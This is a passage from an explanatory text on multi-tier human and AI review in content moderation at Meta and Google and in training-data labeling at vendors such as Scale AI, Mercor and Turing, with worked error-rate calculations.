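The operator can then set a threshold for each kind of violation. On 50,000 videos that the router had forwarded, the fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 61.3%, compared with 36.8% for a conventional classifier. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged videos that break a rule, with recall, the share of violations that the model flags. The model needed 2% as much human-labeled data as the classifier.

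In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos on average, with increases from 22% to 66%. Adding the language model also improved the system's precision by 19%. The paper puts the computing cost at 1.5% of the cost of running the language model on every video.

The researchers tested the language model only on videos the router had passed on, so these results give little evidence about what the router misses. They acknowledge the risk of missed violations but don't measure it. Measuring it would require checking a large sample of discarded videos, as in the earlier example of a million posts.

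### Google's language-model raters

In 2023, Google tested PaLM 2, a language model that is now obsolete, alongside its human raters. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), Thomas, Kelley and colleagues had the model judge 40,000 comments that raters had found to break one of four policies and 10,000 they had found acceptable.

One proposed use of the model was to filter comments before people reviewed them. In a simulation with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable comments, it could discard at least 85% of the acceptable ones while passing on 95% of the harmful ones.

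The results of a live trial were less impressive. The trial used a queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies, and about 90% of the reports turned out to be wrong. To save money, the researchers put all the policies into one prompt. They also simplified the rules so that the model would flag too much rather than too little. They ran the model on 2,700 reported items without letting it affect any decision. It could have removed 41.5% of the queue while still passing 95.1% of the violations to the next stage.

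By these figures, the filter would have discarded about 1,120 items, including about 13 of the roughly 270 violations. It would have cleared about 46% of the acceptable items, a far smaller share than in the simulation. In a queue of a million reports, it would save 415,000 human reviews and miss about 4,900 violations.

Thomas and colleagues also proposed having a person and the model rate the same item. If the ratings differ and the model's confidence is high enough, more people rate the item and the majority decides. In the experiment, 7.4% of the model's decisions differed from those of the original raters. The researchers reviewed 100 disagreements for each policy to see whether the model or the raters had been right.

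| Policy | Model right | Original rater right | Not enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| Election misinformation | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Harassment | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Violent extremism | 34% | 50% | 16% |

The original raters were apparently wrong in a third to a half of these cases. In a separate random check, the researchers disputed at most 2% of the "harmful" labels and 8% of the "acceptable" ones, so disagreement with the model was a good way to find human errors. For example, one rater had probably missed the Nazi code "88" in a friendly-looking comment. But the researchers weren't trained raters, and they couldn't see the conversation around each comment.

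In another trial, the model highlighted the words that seemed to break a rule. Raters' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in speed. But the trial compared raters with their own work from the previous two weeks, so practice may explain part of the gain, as it may in the DeepMind fact-checking study.

### Extra reviews for important users

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also escalates posts because of who wrote them, through a program called cross-check. The program became widely known in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published internal documents about it. Meta then asked for an opinion from the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* describes how the program worked in 2022.

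Part of it covered users on special lists, such as politicians, news outlets, celebrities and business partners. If a listed user's post appeared to break a rule, it could go through up to five reviews:

1. Software or an ordinary moderator found a violation.
2. A regional team with knowledge of the language and country reviewed the post.
3. A central team reviewed it and could make exceptions, for instance because the post was newsworthy.
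4. In difficult cases, the central team consulted policy experts, lawyers and communications staff.
5. In rare cases, senior executives decided.

The post stayed up throughout, and the process ended as soon as any reviewer found no violation. Removal therefore required every reviewer's approval, as in the hierarchies Sah and Stiglitz described. If each of the four later reviewers independently recognized 90% of real violations, a harmful post that needed all four to approve its removal would come down only 66% of the time.

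The reviews were also slow. Meta told the Board that a decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Yet most views of a post come soon after it appears. The footballer Neymar posted a video with intimate images of someone without that person's consent, and it reportedly drew 56 million views before Meta took it down, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

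Posts by other users could get a second review too, if an algorithm ranked them highly on factors such as likely audience size and the chance of a mistake. But the regional teams had to review listed users' posts first. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. Reviewers cleared 70 to 80% of the posts they got to in this queue, so many of the others were probably harmless too.

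Giving more review to posts where a mistake would do more damage is consistent with Chow's rule, in which the case for escalation grows with the loss from a wrong label. The Board objected largely to whose losses Meta counted. Meta chose users for its lists partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, while journalists and human rights activists had no clear route onto the lists. The Board called this unequal treatment and recommended that Meta hide severe violations during review. It also found that Meta had no data showing whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

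Meta has kept the list-based review but renamed it in April 2024, according to Meta's page on the opinion.

### How little reaches the top

At the time of the Board's inquiry, Meta made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even at 99% accuracy, it would have made a million mistakes a day. Cross-check sent about 0.01% of the content that Meta identified for enforcement to reviewers who could weigh its context. If that share applied to all 100 million attempts, these reviewers would have seen about 10,000 a day.

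The Oversight Board is a tier above Meta's own staff and reviews far less content. Case numbers in the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* had reached at least 33 for 2026. At the 2022 rate, Meta would make 36.5 billion enforcement attempts in a year, or roughly one billion for each numbered case.

The Board can affect other posts only if Meta turns its rulings into general rules. In two of the 2026 cases, people had posted videos of sexual harassment on buses in India and Brazil to condemn it. The Board recommended broader exceptions for posts that raise awareness, and clearer guidance for reviewers. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can, but that figure doesn't show how many have changed what moderators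 do.

### More confidence before removal

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts by mistake. It had estimated that 10 to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several reviews before removing a post. It also began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations.

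Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Fewer mistakes don't by themselves show better judgment, because a company that removes half as many posts at the same error rate would make about half as many mistakes. Meta's removals of hateful posts fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

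Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative, and Meta began to publish it later that year. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook is therefore wrong. Meta also says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, but with hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that could be hundreds of millions of mistakes.

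Higher thresholds should also let more harmful posts through. Precision doesn't measure this because it covers only posts that Meta removed, so Meta publishes *prevalence*, an estimate from labeled samples of the share of viewed content that breaks a rule. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and that of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed both increases to people sharing more such content, and said its efforts to make fewer mistakes also contributed to the increase in violent content.

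These changes are small in absolute terms, though violent content rose by roughly 30 to 50%. They are also hard to interpret because the estimates depend on who labels the samples. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work.

Meta has since begun using AI to measure prevalence, and said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. The new method of measurement may explain part of the fall. If the models that label the samples make the same mistakes as those that moderate the posts, the estimate will leave out the violations both miss. An operator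 can guard against this by having people who can't see the model's labels check part of each sample.

### Replacing contract moderators with AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), the company said that these systems "consistently perform better than our current methods" and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Accenture is one of the firms that supply Meta's moderators.

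The plan soon appeared to speed up. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The 90% in that headline comes from a Financial Times report and refers to work, not staff. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

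According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, experts will still write the policies, train the models and check their performance, and people will still make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. This resembles a pipeline that has removed most of its crowd tier and kept the automated judge and the experts.

Some Meta employees, however, told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee calling the situation "a mess". Another said it had become much harder to reach someone who could fix a mistake. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half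 or two thirds of their staff.

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide poor results in languages with little data, and Meta's statement doesn't break the figures down by language. People may also still help on the hardest posts, even if the systems are better on average. In the DeepMind study, the judge was more accurate than the raters overall but did worse on the sentences it escalated. Meta could resolve both questions by publishing the same comparison for escalated posts in each language.

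Civil society groups worry most about countries with little influence over Meta. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* criticizes the company for including integrity staff among the 8,000 people it laid off in May 2026. It argues that weak moderation can threaten public safety in the Global South, where online abuse has turned into persecution offline. But it acknowledges that the old system depended on underpaid workers and exposed them to traumatic material. Automation could spare people much of that material, since the most obvious violations are often the easiest for a model to recognize.

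Regulators have mainly added reporting duties. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish transparency reports every six months. Meta cited this requirement when it stopped publishing its own reports every quarter, so outsiders now get less frequent updates on a quickly changing system.

### Appeals and user reports

Unlike most labeling pipelines, moderation can find errors that the review process missed because the people affected can complain. Someone whose post disappears usually notices and can appeal. Someone who sees a harmful post that the software passed can report it, which sends the post back into the pipeline.

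In this invented example, a platform removes a million posts, 9% of them wrongly, which is close to Meta's error rate on Facebook. Appeals come from 20% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed and 5% of those whose posts were correctly removed.

| | Posts removed | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Correctly removed | 910,000 | 45,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 63,500 |

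Appeals are an efficient way to find mistakes, since reviewers find about one error per 3.5 appeals, whereas a random check of removed posts would find about one per 11. But 72,000 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appeals. The share of appeals that succeed, 28%, is also much higher than the actual error rate of 9%, so the platform still needs random checks to measure that rate.

User reports are less precise. Only about 10% of those in Google's trial were right. But because violations are rare on most platforms, reviewers will still find them far more often by reading reported posts than by picking posts at random.

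Appeals work only if the second reviewer doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Thomas and colleagues recommend never sending an appeal against a model's verdict to the same model. If the platform in the example used a model to hear appeals, and that model repeated 80% of the original errors, only 3,600 of the 18,000 justified appeals would succeed. As Meta automates more of its first decisions, it becomes more important that the people or models hearing appeals are independent.

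Appeals are also available only if the company decides to offer them. In the mid-2010s, Facebook let users appeal when it removed a profile or page, but not when it removed a single post. In 2022, about a third of the content in cross-check was not eligible for appeal to the Oversight Board.

Training data has no such channel by default, because users never see the labels. Even a patient who recognizes that a chatbot's advice about warfarin is bad can't trace it to a label. A developer can partly make up for this by publishing the dataset and inviting corrections, but most of the people who respond will be researchers with time to look.

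Complaints also miss many moderation errors, so the contrast is limited. For example, nobody reports hateful jokes in a private group whose members all enjoy them.

Moderation is also more urgent than dataset labeling. A harmful post can reach millions of people while reviewers discuss it, so the platform has to decide whether to show it in the meantime. A developer can wait for an expert to settle a disputed label because the label does no harm until someone uses the dataset.

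The top tier in content moderation also has a different kind of authority from the experts at the top of a medical labeling pipeline. Meta writes its own rules, so its policy staff can decide whether a joke counts as hate speech, even if outsiders think the rule is wrong. A successful appeal usually shows that a decision didn't follow the platform's policy. Physicians can all agree that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and still be wrong, so a medical label has to be checked against evidence from outside the pipeline.

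Platforms use human ratings to train their classifiers, so moderation decisions can become training data. When an appeal succeeds, the platform has to correct the label in its training set as well as restore the post. Otherwise the next classifier may learn the same mistake and remove similar posts, whose authors will then have to appeal too.

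## Tiered review at data-labeling companies

AI developers buy much of their human-made training and test data from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Turing. Turing sells ready-made and custom datasets, access to human experts, and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks and receives a score. Turing's *Improve Real-World Model Reasoning* lists Anthropic and Nvidia among the company's customers.

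Much of the work is spelling out what a good answer looks like. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers in this industry for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Some write rubrics, and others grade those rubrics or use them to grade chatbot answers. Others write the ideal answer, called a "golden output", or a "reasoning trace" that explains each step toward it, written as the chatbot's own reasoning.

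The AI developer buying the labels is in effect another tier of review. According to Dzieza, the vendor sends the developer a batch and pauses the job while the developer tests how the data affects its model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor budgeted for, the vendor cuts pay or tries to get workers to go faster.

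### From author to final check

Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform and now supplies professionals to AI developers. Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Productivity Index*, describe how the company built a test of professional work in medicine, law, consulting and banking:

1. An expert writes a prompt based on their daily work.
2. A reviewer approves it, asks for specific changes or drops it.
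3. Once the prompt is approved, the expert writes a rubric for grading answers.
4. A reviewer checks the rubric.

To work on this benchmark, experts had to pass an interview and a paid test lasting one to two hours. Language-model tools give task authors immediate feedback, and tasks can go through several rounds of review, with the stages run in series. Mercor published the benchmark under its own name, so it may check the data it sells privately more or less thoroughly.

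Mercor also measured what such reviews miss. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 office tasks for AI agents, which 256 experts wrote and reviewed. Experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch, working only on tasks they had not written or reviewed. The team found a minor problem with the prompt, the rubric or the descriptive data in 10% of these 96 tasks. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 5% to 18%.

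The team applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset, but nobody repeated the other 384 tasks in the same way. Even a small rubric mistake can matter, because an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

This kind of check is expensive. The 96 tasks took an average of 1.37 hours each, or about 130 hours. At $150 an hour, a rate that Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports for highly qualified workers, that time would cost about $20,000, and redoing all 480 tasks about $99,000.

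Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) reports that tax experts wrote a set of 50 tax assignments and that each assignment went through a "three-layer expert review" for correctness, completeness and solvability. That could mean that three people each checked everything, or that each layer covered one of the three qualities. If every reviewer catches 70% of the errors they look for and they miss errors independently, the first arrangement leaves 2.7% of errors and the second leaves 30%.

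*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a customer's account of review at Turing, which the research team hired to check AI-written mathematical proofs step by step. In a pilot, the team labeled three proofs themselves, compared notes with Turing's annotators and revised the instructions. Turing then reviewed each annotation in three more rounds, while the team spot-checked batches as they arrived. The work took more than 500 hours. Few customers could give a large order this much attention, but a pilot takes little work and can reveal unclear instructions before they affect thousands of labels.

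On large projects, most labeled items may never be reviewed. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project that labeled personal information in text in several languages. The project had a quality assurance team and quality managers, but the team reviewed only 10 to 15% of the production data because of the time and cost. If the reviewed items were a random sample, at least 85% of the errors would be in items that nobody reviewed. The team also counted the types of error for each region, which could help it find and correct similar errors in the unreviewed items.

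### Scale's expert reasoning data

Scale AI sells difficult problems with worked answers, written by people with PhDs, for training models to reason. In a 2025 account, the company says that at least three people handle every item. One expert solves the problem, and a second solves it without seeing the first answer. They discuss it if needed to reach a consensus. A final human check follows, and it is the only step that can catch a mistake both experts make.

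Scale then added an automated stage before that final check. Two language models solve the problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the human answer, they debate for several rounds, and a third model gives a verdict.

On a private set of more than 500 problems, the debate caught 82% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. It also flagged more correct answers as wrong, by an average of 29 percentage points across Scale's tests. Scale considers the extra false alarms acceptable because the debate catches more errors. The models were small open-weight ones that are now obsolete. Scale runs open-weight models on its own servers to keep customers' data confidential.

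That depends on how common wrong answers are. Scale balanced its test sets so that half the answers were wrong, far more than a vendor should expect after two experts have solved each problem. The table applies the reported differences to 1,000 answers, first with half of them wrong, as in the tests, and then with 9% wrong. The calculation is rough because the 29 points are an average over several tests.

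| Wrong answers in the batch | Additional wrong answers caught | Additional correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (as in Scale's tests) | 295 | 145 |
| 90 | 53 | 264 |

In the test mix, the debate catches two additional wrong answers for every additional false alarm, but in the other batch it raises five additional false alarms for every additional wrong answer it catches. If experts recheck that batch's 317 additional flagged answers at $50 each, each additional error found costs about $300, compared with about $560 for random checks. But if the vendor discards flagged answers, it loses a large share of its correct ones. The lost answers are probably to the hardest problems, which the customer is paying for, because the debaters flag answers they can't reach themselves.

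Scale's own final reviewers had decided which answers in the private set were wrong, so the 82% measures how well the debate reproduces their judgment. If the debate caught an error the reviewers had missed, the test would have counted it as a false alarm.

When Scale used the debate in production, the share of items that people flagged at the last review fell from 9% to 1%. The share flagged can differ from the share that was wrong. Reviewers may have flagged less because fewer errors reached them, or because they trusted answers that had already passed an automated check. People also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

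If all of the original 9% were real errors and Scale's debate caught 82% of them, roughly 1.6% of the answers would still have been wrong at the last review, but the reviewers flagged only 1%. The debate may have worked better in production than in the test, or the reviewers may have missed more than a third of the remaining errors. Scale could find out which by sending known wrong answers through the pipeline and counting how many reach the end.

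Scale AI also used the debate to give experts hints while they were still working, without showing them the correct answer. Only 15% of contributors engaged with the hints, but 87% of those (about 13% of all contributors) changed a wrong answer to a correct one. However, if the same models advise contributors and then check their work, a contributor who follows bad advice will probably pass the check.

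### Archie and the 97% acceptance rate

In June 2026, Scale described a broader system called Archie. AI agents check each annotation against the project's rules, and human experts review "edge cases" and set the standards. Some checks need a single call to a model, while others involve web searches, other tools or a debate between several agents.

Archie, as Scale describes it, is closer to a confidence cascade than to the serial review used for reasoning data. Scale doesn't explain how it defines an edge case, what share of annotations qualify, or whether people also check a random sample of the rest. Without such a sample, an error Archie made with high confidence would reach the customer without human review.

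Scale tunes Archie's prompts automatically on a set of ideal examples and requires Archie to match expert reviewers on pre-delivery checks before using it. Matching experts on average is a reasonable minimum, but Archie could still do worse than they do on an unusual subject and could learn mistakes that the reviewers share.

Scale says that the AI developers it works with accept 97% of its data "on the first pass". This is evidence that customers seldom send work back, and a vendor with serious quality problems would struggle to reach that rate. It doesn't mean that 97% of the labels are correct, and Scale doesn't say whether the figure counts single items or whole batches, or how customers decide what to accept.

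The acceptance rule can greatly change the share of batches a customer accepts. Suppose that 5% of the labels in every batch are wrong, and the customer checks 50 items per batch and recognizes every error. The customer will accept 96% of batches if it allows up to five errors in the sample, but only 28% if it allows at most one.

Customers can also miss errors. If a customer checked every item and rejected 3%, but recognized only 60% of the wrong labels, the true error rate would be 5%. A customer that checked labels with a language model might miss the same errors as Archie. Training a model on the data is a better test, but the result comes after delivery, and the developer has little reason to publish it.

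The figure also covers only the customers that Scale had in 2026. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale in June 2025, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in the company and hired its founder. Google left around the same time. The timing suggests that they left because of Meta's investment rather than bad data, but the figure excludes their opinions of recent work. If Meta is among the customers counted, part of the figure comes from a company that owns 49% of Scale.

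### The Bulba project

In 2025, Inc. magazine reported that unqualified people had overwhelmed the review system of "Bulba Experts", a Scale project that was supposed to use specialists to help train Google's AI. According to internal documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024 (summarized in Landymore, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*).

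Former contractors told Inc. that many people were paid for submitting nonsense, and that some who were caught came back by hiding their location. Google's project required certain degrees, but a former manager who reviewed submissions said nobody verified them. The manager also said that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, and that there weren't enough staff to track spammers down. Supervisors were advised to check for machine-written text with ZeroGPT, a type of general detector that is often unreliable.

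Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery.

Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted and Scale's reply is about what Google received. Neither Scale nor Google has given a figure for how much spam got through. The same safeguards let through more spam when more is submitted. If the final check catches 90% of spam and passes all honest work, spam will make up about 0.5% of delivered items when it is 5% of submissions, and about 6% when it is 40% of submissions. If overworked reviewers then catch only 60% of the spam, its share of delivered items rises to 21%.

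Final review is therefore a poor substitute for choosing contributors carefully. Scale's 2026 account describes software that checks for machine-written text, suspicious behavior and gibberish, and a model that matches people to projects based on their skills and past work. The Bulba project ended long before Archie, so it is weak evidence about the quality of Scale's data today.

### From crowd workers to professionals

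Vendors now compete on their workers' qualifications. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 contributors with degrees.

According to Dzieza, the change came about because grading by ordinary workers had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was an exception, because a model could learn from automatic tests of its code. AI companies then began paying professionals in other fields to write detailed criteria for good work, so that models could learn from those too.

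The highest rates are not typical. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, less than one hour's pay at $150. Of four journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, two earned more from AI work than from journalism, and two usually earned less.

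The shift to professionals has added an expensive tier without eliminating low-paid labeling at the same companies. Dzieza describes a Mercor project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended it in November 2025 and invited workers to a new project that turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour.

Time pressure can lead experts to break rules too. One retail expert's target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off her computer's monitoring software and asked chatbots for help, which data companies strictly forbid. Surge's work platform regularly drops people without explanation, so they never find out whether a reviewer disliked their work or what they should have done differently.

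Review matters more when AI developers want only tasks that their current models fail, which they often do. Workers call these tasks "stumpers". A model can fail a task because the problem is too hard or because the reference answer is wrong. Suppose that 5% of draft tasks have a wrong reference answer, and that a model fails 95% of those and 20% of the rest. Of the tasks it fails, 20% will have a wrong reference answer. If a better model still fails 95% of the tasks with wrong answers but only 5% of the rest, that share rises to 50%, even though the task writers are as careful as before.

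Stumpers have already become harder to write. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that in late 2025 his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most, because the models could find the right papers even on obscure theories and languages. The most direct protection against faulty stumpers is to have a second expert solve each one without seeing the answer, but this roughly doubles the expert time spent on the tasks that take longest.

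### What vendors and customers keep private

Data companies collect figures that would help outsiders judge their reviews. Besimple AI, which supplies audio data to AI developers, advertised for a *Strategic Projects Lead* to manage contributors, reviewers and quality leads. The person hired would write acceptance criteria and monitor each project's rejection rate, rework rate, cost and profit margin. If a vendor publishes only its acceptance rate, outsiders can't tell how much work was redone to reach it.

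Workers can reveal little, because their contracts forbid them to describe projects in any detail and managers refer to the customer only as "the client". Some information has leaked by accident. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open, and in some cases edit, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Instructions can show what reviewers were told to look for but not how many errors they missed.

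The most useful missing number is the error rate in data that a customer has already accepted. The vendor or the customer could measure it by having new experts redo a random sample, as Mercor did with its public benchmark, and could publish the result without naming the other company or releasing the data. Buyers could then compare vendors' error rates, as long as the vendors didn't choose the experts.

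## Review tiers in datasets published by AI developers

Labeling vendors rarely disclose how many errors remain in their data, but AI developers sometimes publish a dataset and explain how they checked it. They disclose more about test sets than about training data because they want other people to trust and use their tests, while the data behind a commercial model is usually a trade secret. The training datasets they publish support only narrow claims about *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Neither of the two preference datasets described next shows how a developer checks the data for its best models.

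### Checking annotators instead of labels

Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta collected it. In each comparison, a person picked the answer they preferred out of four. The instructions asked for opinions, so no expert could correct a choice. Meta and its labeling vendor instead checked whether people were paying attention.

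Each annotator first completed ten training tasks. In this phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the question. For example, the answers to a request for a school science essay might be an essay, a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more tests. It also held back each group of about 500 annotators until the group had passed 85% of its tests.

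These rules were lenient. The average annotator did ten tasks, and 9.4% of tasks were tests, so the average annotator saw slightly less than one test. If tests were assigned at random, someone who clicked without reading would have had only about a 15% chance of failing two. The group rule was no stricter. If careful annotators passed every test and random clickers passed a quarter, a group of 500 could include 100 random clickers and still reach an 85% pass rate.

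The written explanations were probably a better check. Auditors at Meta and the vendor rated explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 training conversations, and a group could start the main phase only if at least 85% were of medium or high quality. In that phase, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. Meta removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or appeared to be using AI. It removed more than 350 people in total.

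The audits also affected whose opinions the dataset contains. Annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor could check them in every country. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent people in places where nobody speaks English.

### Using human labels to filter a model's labels

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese preference dataset built by the social media company Xiaohongshu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. People labeled 37,618 comparisons, about 10% of the total, and GPT-4o labeled the other 332,370. The team then trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's labels.

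GPT-4o compared every pair of answers to a question, and its choices sometimes formed a loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking can fit all three choices, so the filter looked for these loops and used the reward model to remove enough choices to leave a consistent order.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, but it would rank the long, friendly answer about warfarin first every time. To limit this bias, the team kept equal numbers of pairs where the preferred answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. Even so, the answers GPT-4o preferred averaged 458 characters and the ones it rejected averaged 394, a gap of 16%. In the human-labeled part, the gap was 2%. The two parts contain different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

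People labeled the entire accompanying test set. For each question, different annotators ranked overlapping groups of three answers. When their rankings formed a loop, software merged the answers in the loop and recorded no preference among them. Merging them is cheaper than asking an expert, but it treats careless mistakes and real differences of opinion the same way.

A reward model trained on the combined dataset agreed with the test labels on 83 to 86% of comparisons, compared with about 75% for the best existing models. This lead may be partly due to the human labels in both sets following the same procedure.

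### Three or more reviews for every task

OpenAI's GDPval tests whether models can do professional work, such as drafting a legal memo or preparing a sales forecast. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

The review process was serial:

1. OpenAI's models screened each task for problems such as missing files or work that would take only five minutes. Authors could ignore this feedback, and the models couldn't change a task.
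2. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements.
3. Someone from the same occupation judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given.
4. Another expert worked with the author on revisions until the task was good enough.

Every task got at least three human reviews and an average of five, for a total of about 6,600 expert reviews. The automated tier could only make suggestions, so its mistakes couldn't keep a task from reaching a human reviewer.

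OpenAI found most of its reviewers among the people who wrote its tasks. Its researchers first read every task and promoted writers whose work was consistently good. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who trained and promoted others. Promoting writers gives people a reason to write tasks carefully, and it makes reviewers of people who know how difficult the work is. But lead reviewers may promote people who share their idea of a good task, which can spread one group's habits. The researchers kept checking approved tasks, which helps, but they may not notice a mistake that a nurse or an engineer would recognize.

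Even after all this review, experts rated 8.4% of the 1,320 tasks (about 111) underspecified. Two experts could reasonably produce different work for such a task, though the task itself isn't necessarily wrong.

Grading the results is a separate labeling problem. Experts compared models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, counting it as partial agreement when only one called a tie. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 66% of the time, but did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models tend to favor their own output.

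OpenAI offers an automated grader because expert grading is expensive. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, worth $86 at typical wages. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so testing one model would cost about $170,000 at that price, though later comparisons on the same task are presumably quicker.

### Running a task before approving it

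Reading a task can't show whether its files open or its scoring program works. Two university-led tests from 2026 therefore require someone, or some model, to run each task. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) describe five gates for *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long professional tasks led by the University of California, Berkeley:

1. An advisory committee helps recruit specialists.
2. A specialist submits a past project, with AI tools helping to fill in missing details.
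3. Reviewers accept the proposal or ask for revisions, much as they would with a conference paper.
4. Engineers build the task and do a trial run. If something is missing, the task goes back to the specialist.
5. A committee of experts checks the reference answer, the scoring limits and whether the instructions contain enough information.

The paper counts 1,490 task versions, but 323 of them (22%) were still waiting for quality control. A benchmark can therefore have collected many more tasks than have passed its final check.

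In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an AI agent audits each draft, attempts the task as a test-taker would, and gives a verdict from "Reject" to "Strong Accept". Drafts rated "Accept" or better go to two randomly chosen human reviewers, who must both approve. Like the hierarchies of Sah and Stiglitz, this rule can reject good items, but rejected drafts return to their authors for revision.

Small error rates in the benchmark's automated grading can add up. The grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria, but a submission must meet every criterion, and each level has about 27. If errors were independent and equally common in both directions, a flawless submission would pass only about 42% of the time. Claude Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels on its first attempt, partly because first levels have fewer criteria, but probably also because the grader's errors are clustered in certain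 submissions or are mostly too lenient.

### How Humanity's Last Exam selected for wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam included only questions that were difficult for AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI built the test from questions by nearly 1,000 experts. One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

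For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), question writers tried their questions on leading models, and only questions that the models failed went to human reviewers.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to stump the models | More than 70,000 |
| Questions sent to expert reviewers | About 13,000 |
| Questions in the final set after two rounds of review | 2,500 |

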